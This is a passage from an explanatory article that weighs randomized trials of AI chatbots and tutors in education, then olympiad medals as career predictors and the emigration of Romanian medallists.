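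Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when they have it produce their work, although neither use consistently improves learning. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), an article in the American newspaper Education Week, says the review's insights "aren't clear-cut".

Other summaries of the research are more positive, perhaps too positive. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit of 39 papers that each pooled many studies of AI in education. All 39 had positive findings, but the audit found serious flaws in them, so the individual trials are a safer guide.

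Researchers usually report the results of such trials in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores spread around the average. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of a typical group to about the 60th percentile.

### A gain in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI ran one of the largest school trials of chatbots, reported in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). It involved 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Half the classes, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini chatbot in about half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The others had their usual lessons. Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488), so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

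Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, set the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. Teachers in both groups received the same training, so the gain can't be due to that.

These students worked in pairs with goals and starting questions from their teachers, then discussed what they had learned as a class, so they weren't relying only on a chatbot. They used Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which is designed to build understanding instead of handing over answers. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that Gemini asked guiding questions in 76 per cent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2 per cent. The share of students' questions that simply sought a solution fell from 25 per cent in the first week to 10 per cent in the last. The trial is good evidence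 that AI can help in a well-run lesson, but it doesn't show what happens when a pupil uses ChatGPT alone to meet a deadline.

### A loss in Maryland

The University of Maryland got the opposite result with its own AI tutor. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. Half the instructors, chosen at random, added the tutor to their course websites. In comparisons between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower with the tutor, which would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

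However, only about 15 per cent of the students who had access to the tutor ever opened it, and about 40 per cent of those had only one session (Bartanen, 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*). If the whole loss of 0.29 SD came from students who used the tutor, their grades must have fallen by an average of 0.29 / 0.15, or about 1.9 SD. That would put an average student in the bottom 3 per cent, which is hard to believe after one or two sessions with a chatbot.

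Something else probably explains much of the difference. With only 30 instructors, a few who marked more strictly or taught less well could shift the result, even though the tutor was assigned at random. Having the tutor may also have changed how instructors ran their courses. Students in sections with the tutor took much less part in online activities (0.90 SD lower), but most of them never opened the tutor, so they can't have been using it instead.

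The Maryland tutor was also set up differently from the one in Sierra Leone. It gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) quotes Liu as saying that AI in education is neither "all good" nor "all bad". His trial is better evidence that a university can add an AI tutor and see no benefit than that chatbots make students learn less.

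Other recent trials are more encouraging. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI tools instructors designed for their own classes improved learning by 0.32 SD, measured mostly in supervised pen-and-paper exams. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.19 SD across 14 other experiments, but in its own experiment the benefit of AI faded over time. Students who use AI therefore do not generally learn less, although some do.

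### Better homework, worse exams

The clearest case is an experiment in Turkey by Bastani and colleagues (2025), one of the 52 studies in the Stanford review. About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. Some used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window. Others used a version with guidance from teachers, built to give hints without giving the answer. A third group had no AI.

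The ordinary chatbot improved the students' marks during practice. But in an exam without AI, students who had practised with the chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI (about 50 points instead of 60, for example). Students who had used the version with hints largely avoided this loss.

The likely explanation is that a student who can get a full solution from a chatbot may finish an exercise without working through the steps that the exam tests. High marks for the exercise then hide the problem from the student and the teacher.

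AI doesn't always harm exam results in this way. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a trial with 153 university students learning to write mathematical proofs. Those who received AI help early scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the exam, which they took without AI, they scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for an earlier exam, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 5.60 points to a gain of 0.66. This result is consistent with either a small loss or no effect, but it does suggest that the higher homework scores didn't reflect better learning.

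### Do people lose skills they already have?

The Turkish study compared students who used AI to practise material for an upcoming exam with others who practised without it. It shows that some students learned less with AI, but not that they forgot mathematics they already knew, so it isn't proof that AI erodes the ability to think. *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites a finding from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that students often do better work with AI, but that the gains tend to disappear, and sometimes reverse, when they lose access to it. That finding doesn't show that students lost existing skills either.

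To show that a skill has eroded, researchers would have to test people on something they can already do, let some of them use AI for months, take it away and test everyone again. None of the studies of students in the Stanford review does quite this. Barcaui (2025), Contractor and Reyes (2026), Gardella and colleagues (2026) and Heldreth and colleagues (2026) came closest, in four experiments where they tested people again some time after they had used AI.

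| Experiment | Participants | Time until the later test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcaui | 85 business students in Brazil | 45 days | Lower scores after preparing a presentation with ChatGPT |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 US undergraduates | 1 week | Higher knowledge scores after learning a topic with AI |
| Gardella and colleagues | 22 programmers at a US university | About 1 week | No benefit from having used an AI coding assistant |
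| Heldreth and colleagues | 58 US high-school students | 3 to 7 days | Higher scores than with a digital textbook |

The longest follow-up, at 45 days, also had the most worrying result. But the Brazilian students who used ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, so they may have remembered less simply because they studied less. Learning less is still a real drawback of using AI, but it differs from losing an ability, since the students had to learn the subject of the presentation.

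The programmers' performance fell further after they worked with the AI assistant than after they worked with a human partner. Part of any such fall comes from losing the help, which had raised the first score. With 22 participants, the experiment provides little evidence about skill.

A much larger study by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) offers slightly more direct evidence. It analysed 3.2 million answers on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, from before and after the release of ChatGPT. It compared written problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which are harder. After ChatGPT appeared, older students spent less time on the written problems when unsupervised. In supervised checks of what they had retained, their odds of answering a written problem correctly fell by about 25 per cent relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would take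 a student from 80 per cent right (odds of 4 to 1) to 75 per cent (3 to 1).

The effect is modest but worrying because it appears in ordinary use on a large scale. However, the students were not assigned at random, and those who let a chatbot do the practice may never have learned the method.

Some press reports go well beyond such evidence. In October, Burtea (2026) told Romanian readers in *Eram la spital și copilul întreba AI-ul când plecăm acasă* that, according to studies, even ten minutes with a chatbot makes adults slower thinkers. People may well be slower just after getting help, but that doesn't show they have lost an ability.

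Thury-Burileanu's fear is hard to test because it concerns people who rely on chatbots alone, perhaps for years. The students in Sierra Leone used Gemini for about 15 hours on average, and those in Turkey practised for six. Someone who hands over every essay and calculation would plausibly get worse at both, since most skills fade without practice, but these trials neither confirm that nor rule it out.

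The distinction between losing a skill and never acquiring it may matter less for a child. A pupil who has a chatbot write every essay from the age of 11 has little writing skill to lose but may never acquire it, and the result at 18 would look much the same.

### Which kinds of use help?

The best way to test whether it matters how people use AI is to give everyone the same AI and change only how they use it. Gallegos did something close to this with a university's course assistant, GPT-UAI. Students who received guidance on using it to learn for the final exam scored 0.21 standard deviations higher and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass. Together with the Turkish experiment, this is fairly strong evidence that how students use AI matters.

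It is harder to say which use is best. The Turkish result suggests that a chatbot should give hints instead of answers, but an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2026), also in the Stanford review, suggests the opposite. Among 199 US college students, those who immediately received the correct answer with an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes an experiment in which 334 university students prepared for an economics exam. Students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor outperformed those who had to wait ten minutes for it.

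A good explanation can evidently teach even when it includes the answer. Students who are studying for an exam and want to understand the subject will probably read the explanation, while those who want to finish their homework may just copy the answer. If so, the student's purpose matters as much as the design of the tool.

Underuse can be a problem too. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor on the practice site Khan Academy, over two school years. Nearly all the students tried it, but the typical student sent it a message in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Their gains were similar to those from practising without AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports another trial, with 6,997 US middle-school students. The results were most promising when students had to answer three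 questions correctly in a row before moving on, but even then the gains were small and limited to material they had practised. Many pupils will choose an easier chatbot over a tutor that makes them think.

Students are not good judges of which study method helps them most. Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) had 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England study two texts by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. The pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, but those who used it alone understood and remembered the least.

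The two medallists may also find their advice easier to follow than most people would. In Sierra Leone, students who were already good at mathematics gained more. In an experiment by Anand and Idan (2026), 179 US undergraduates, most of them engineering students, spent three days learning about machine learning, Thury-Burileanu's subject. ChatGPT improved their results, and those who were better at questioning it and checking its answers benefited most.

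The best-supported of the three claims is that the effect depends on how people use AI. AI makes students learn less in some settings, especially when they can get solutions to their practice exercises, but not in general. There is no good evidence yet from students that it takes away abilities they already had. His advice to use AI as a help in thinking is therefore sounder than the prediction he bases it on. A student who wants to follow it can test themselves by trying the next problem without the chatbot.

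## What does an olympiad medal predict, and do medallists return home?

Thury-Burileanu hopes to study in the United States, Britain or the Netherlands, wherever he can get the best training in computer science and AI. According to Sîrbu, he would then like to return to Romania and help develop AI there. He thinks Romania's young talent can produce results if the country also has education, infrastructure and people willing to build.

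It is too early to know how well an IOAI medal predicts a career, because the first medallists won theirs in 2024. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is much older, and economists have traced what its contestants did in the decades after they competed.

### What became of 4,710 young mathematicians

*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) tracked all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000 by looking up their names in databases of mathematics doctorates, publications and citations. Because the study started from the contestants, its sample includes those who never became mathematicians.

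About 22 per cent of contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) earned a doctorate in mathematics. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra IMO point, out of 42, was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted these outcomes best.

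The gap was widest for the greatest achievements. A gold medallist was about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of ten leading departments. Only about ten contestants, or 0.2 per cent, won the medal, so that ratio is based on very few people. Scores are a poor guide to any one contestant's future, accounting for only about 8 per cent of the variation in doctorates, publications and citations.

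Contestants from poorer countries achieved less in mathematics than those from rich countries with the same score. For low-income countries, the paper reports a gap of 34 per cent in publications and 56 per cent in citations. It takes these percentages directly from the regression coefficients, but the regressions use logarithms, so the coefficients need converting. The converted gaps, shown below, are somewhat smaller. They are still approximate, because the paper adds one to every count to include people with no publications.

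| Country's income group in 2000 | Chance of a mathematics doctorate | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | (comparison group) | (comparison group) | (comparison group) |
| Upper middle | 4 points lower | 8% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Lower middle | 10 points lower | 18% fewer | 27% fewer |
| Low | 15 points lower | 29% fewer | 43% fewer |

Romania was in the lower-middle-income group in 2000. The World Bank now classes it as a high-income country, so the gap is probably smaller for today's Romanian students.

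Agarwal and Gaule can't say what causes the gap. Weaker universities and a need to earn money sooner are obvious possible causes. Students in poorer countries may also train harder for the contest, in which case the same score would reflect less underlying ability. Or they may care more about getting into a good university than about mathematics.

### From mathematics to AI

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a more useful comparison for Thury-Burileanu, whose earlier medals were in computing. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) traced the top 100 contestants in each of five science olympiads in 2000 to see who earned a doctorate in any subject. It also counted the medallists among recent winners of 126 major science prizes. In the table, a rate of 10 means ten times the rate among people with a first degree from one of ten leading universities.

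| | Mathematics (IMO) | Informatics (IOI) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 contestants who earned a doctorate | 65% | 46% |
| Prize rate of gold medallists | 70 | 17 |
| Prize rate of silver medallists | 24 | 4 |
| Prize rate of bronze medallists | 9 | 6 |

Informatics medals predict prizes less well than mathematics medals, but the estimates are rough because IOI contestants won only ten prizes between them. That small number may be why bronze medallists appear to do better than silver medallists. Even in mathematics, only one gold medallist in 56 won a major prize. In the 2024 draft of *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025), olympiad medallists won 5 per cent of the prizes. In the 2025 abstract, they won 10 per cent of the "most prestigious" ones, so the share evidently depends a good deal on which prizes are counted.

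Doctorates and prizes are a narrow test of success in computing. Starting a company or writing widely used software would count in these figures only if it also led to a prize. Vitalik Buterin, who won bronze at the IOI, later created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and three members of OpenAI's founding team had competed in olympiads.

The mathematical results may not apply well to AI for other reasons too. Much AI research requires large teams and expensive computers, while a mathematician can work with pen and paper, so a person's employer may matter more in AI. Mathematics contests also choose from far more students. About 18 million pupils enter Brazil's olympiad for public schools, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this wide reach may partly explain why mathematics medals predict so much. The IOAI has had only three editions. Its medallists will also start work when software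 can already solve many olympiad problems, which was not true for anyone in these studies.

### Does the medal itself help?

The ability and persistence that win a medal are also useful in a career, so medallists might do just as well without the medals. One way to isolate a medal's effect is to compare students just above and just below a cutoff. At the 2000 IMO, 30 points earned gold and 29 earned silver. Students with those scores were almost equally good, so if the gold medal itself helped their careers, those with 30 points should have done better afterwards.

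*Finding Young Einsteins* notes that Agarwal and Gaule made this comparison in their 2020 study and found no sign that a better medal made a doctorate more likely. Their estimates were imprecise, so a small effect is possible.

The test also can't detect benefits that students on both sides of the cutoff share, such as being able to put the IMO on a university application. A Romanian who won gold at the 2016 physics olympiad said in Revista Cariere's *Medaliile rămân, olimpicii pleacă* that the contest's prestige played a significant part in his admission to Harvard, though it would not have been enough alone.

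Both students have also trained for an olympiad. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) describes an experiment in which some of 620 gifted students from 44 countries were randomly given places on an 18-week advanced mathematics course. About half of those given places barely took part. For students who engaged fully, Agarwal and Gaule estimate a gain of 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 75th percentile. Preparing for an olympiad can therefore make students better at mathematics even if they don't win a medal.

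### Medallists who move abroad

Thury-Burileanu's wish to study abroad is common among olympiad contestants. In 2019, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues surveyed 610 former IMO contestants, most of them recent, for *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (2021). They asked where the contestants had taken their first degree and where they would have studied if they could have gone anywhere.

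| Place of study | Developing countries: actual | Developing countries: preferred | Advanced countries: actual | Advanced countries: preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 66% | 6% | 21% |
| United Kingdom | 6% | 15% | 12% | 25% |
| Another foreign country | 18% | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| Home country | 51% | 11% | 79% | 51% |

Money explains much of the difference between where students wanted to study and where they did. Among respondents from developing countries, 57 per cent said tuition or living costs were a very important reason for not applying to American universities. Only about one in eight of all respondents said the same of the immigration climate. Respondents also chose between hypothetical offers, such as Stanford without funding and Carnegie Mellon with it. Students from developing countries chose the funded place 27 percentage points more often than other students.

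The same paper compares the citation-weighted mathematics publications of about 2,200 IMO medallists from 1981 to 2000. With country, year and IMO score held equal, medallists working in the United States produced about 5.2 times as much as those working in their home countries. The ratio was 2.8 for Britain and 3.2 for all other destinations, which include the Netherlands. The American advantage over Britain is uncertain because the ranges implied by the standard errors overlap, at roughly 3.4 to 8.0 for the United States and 1.3 to 5.7 for Britain.

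These ratios probably exaggerate the benefit of moving. The most ambitious medallists may be the most likely to leave, and an IMO score does not measure ambition. The researchers could find a current job and location for only 55 per cent of the medallists, and they assumed the rest were still in their home countries. Someone who had moved to London and left mathematics could therefore count as having stayed at home and published nothing.

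The method also puts medallists who went abroad and came back in the same group as those who never left, so it can't show how well Thury-Burileanu's plan to study abroad and then work in Romania has turned out for others.

### How many Romanians study abroad?

*Enigma numărului de studenți români care studiază în străinătate* (Gheorghe, 2026) reports that the Romanian state has no exact count of Romanians studying abroad, and puts the number in the tens of thousands. UNESCO figures in Campus France's *Fiche mobilité Roumanie* (2024) give 31,597 for 2022, or 6 per cent of Romanian students. Two of Thury-Burileanu's three preferred countries are the top two destinations.

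| Destination | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 9,846 | 8,901 |
| Netherlands | 2,768 | 5,544 |
| Moldova | 1,989 | 3,162 |
| Germany | 2,521 | 3,046 |
| All countries | 31,249 | 31,597 |

Brexit probably explains part of the shift from Britain to the Netherlands. In 2021, new students from the EU lost the right to pay the lower domestic fees at English universities, but Romanians still pay domestic fees at Dutch ones.

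The total looks too low. In the data, the number of students outside the ten main destinations fell from 3,801 to 727 in three years, which suggests that some countries, perhaps including the United States, are missing from the 2022 figures. UNESCO also counted only 2,235 Romanian students in France in 2022, while the French ministry counted 4,716 in 2023–24. The ministry may include Romanians who grew up in France.

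None of these figures shows how many students return. Stanciuc reports a European Commission finding that Romania has trouble keeping its computing graduates, which suggests that many leave even after studying at home.

The evidence on olympiad medallists is mostly anecdotal. PressOne's *Aurul lui Enescu* (2018) profiles Bogdan Enescu, who won gold at the IMO about 40 years earlier and now teaches mathematics at his old school in Buzău. The article says nearly all the other medallists left, but gives no count.

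A survey from around 2015, reported by Revista Cariere, at least has numbers. It covered more than 1,500 pupils and teachers at Romania's national olympiads and asked the pupils whether they would study abroad:

- 28 per cent would go only with a scholarship;
- 17 per cent would go whatever the cost;
- 13 per cent would go but intended to return;
- 18 per cent would not go;
- 24 per cent were undecided.

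Fifty-eight per cent of the pupils were willing to leave, and fewer than a quarter of those said they would come back. The true share planning to return may have been higher, because a pupil who also needed a scholarship had to choose between the two answers. These were only teenagers' intentions, and Thury-Burileanu's plans are also still intentions.

### Does Romania lose when they leave?

Romania arguably loses when a medallist emigrates, because it pays for the student's schooling and contest training while another country gets the taxes, the research and any company the graduate starts. It may also lose a future teacher like Enescu, who has spent his career teaching in Buzău.

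Olympiad success may even speed up the departures. Lee (2025), in *From Medals to Momentum*, found that when a country's IMO results improved, its later contestants were more likely to study abroad and to attend one of the world's top 100 universities. This is a correlation, but it would be expected if better results bring better offers.

Emigrants also send money home. ANSA's *Romania* (2018) reports that 3.6 million Romanians had left in 20 years and that emigrants had sent back €55 billion since the country joined the EU in 2007, or about €5 billion a year. This money is a strong argument in favour of emigration as a whole but a weak one in the case of medallists, who are a tiny fraction of those who leave and matter mainly for their ideas and skills.

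Contacts are more relevant to them. The man who coordinated Romania's mathematics olympiads for almost 20 years writes in Tribuna Învățământului's *55 de ani printre elevii talentați la matematică* that many former students are now his colleagues and friends, including some at major universities abroad. Such people can supervise Romanian doctoral students or help younger pupils apply. The Harvard student also said he wanted to support later olympiad pupils and contribute to Romanian research or business, although he planned to do his doctorate in the United States.

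The chance to leave also gives pupils a reason to train. Another gold medallist from the 2016 physics olympiad told Revista Cariere that the main reason for taking part was to gain access to the best universities. Without that chance, fewer pupils might prepare so hard, and fewer of the students who stay in Romania would be well trained.

The balance depends largely on what a medallist would have done at home. Romania clearly loses when someone leaves who could have done equally good work in Bucharest. It would gain much less by keeping someone whose work is possible only at a few foreign universities or companies. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that scientific output would rise by 42 per cent if every IMO contestant who wanted to study in the United States could do so. They assume that moving causes the whole difference in output between those who move and those who stay, and they estimate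 the gain to the world, not Romania's share of it.

### What might bring them back?

None of the studies of medallists' careers tests why people return. They do show that funding affects where students go, so a good scholarship in Romania might keep some from leaving at 18, but it would not necessarily bring back a 30-year-old with a job in Amsterdam.

A graduate who returned after three years in Denmark told Radio Romania International that she had wanted a change and felt much more at home in Romania. The second physics medallist thought he was unlikely to return. He expected to need a strong university nearby and did not consider universities one of Romania's strengths. He also saw no reason why it should matter which country he solved equations in.

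Studying abroad may not involve a decision to emigrate. Bursa's *Study* reports that IntegralEdu, a company that handles applications to foreign universities, says young people in the region now see studying abroad as a normal stage in professional development. The company has an interest in saying so, but the description fits Thury-Burileanu's plan.

Whether he can carry it out will depend partly on what jobs Romania can offer him. Agarwal and colleagues cite IMPA, a public mathematics institute in Brazil that draws people from all over South America, as evidence that a centre outside the richest countries can attract talent. A similar institute in Romania would meet the physicist's objection. An AI institute would also need enough computing power to compete with foreign laboratories, which would make it much more expensive than a mathematics institute.
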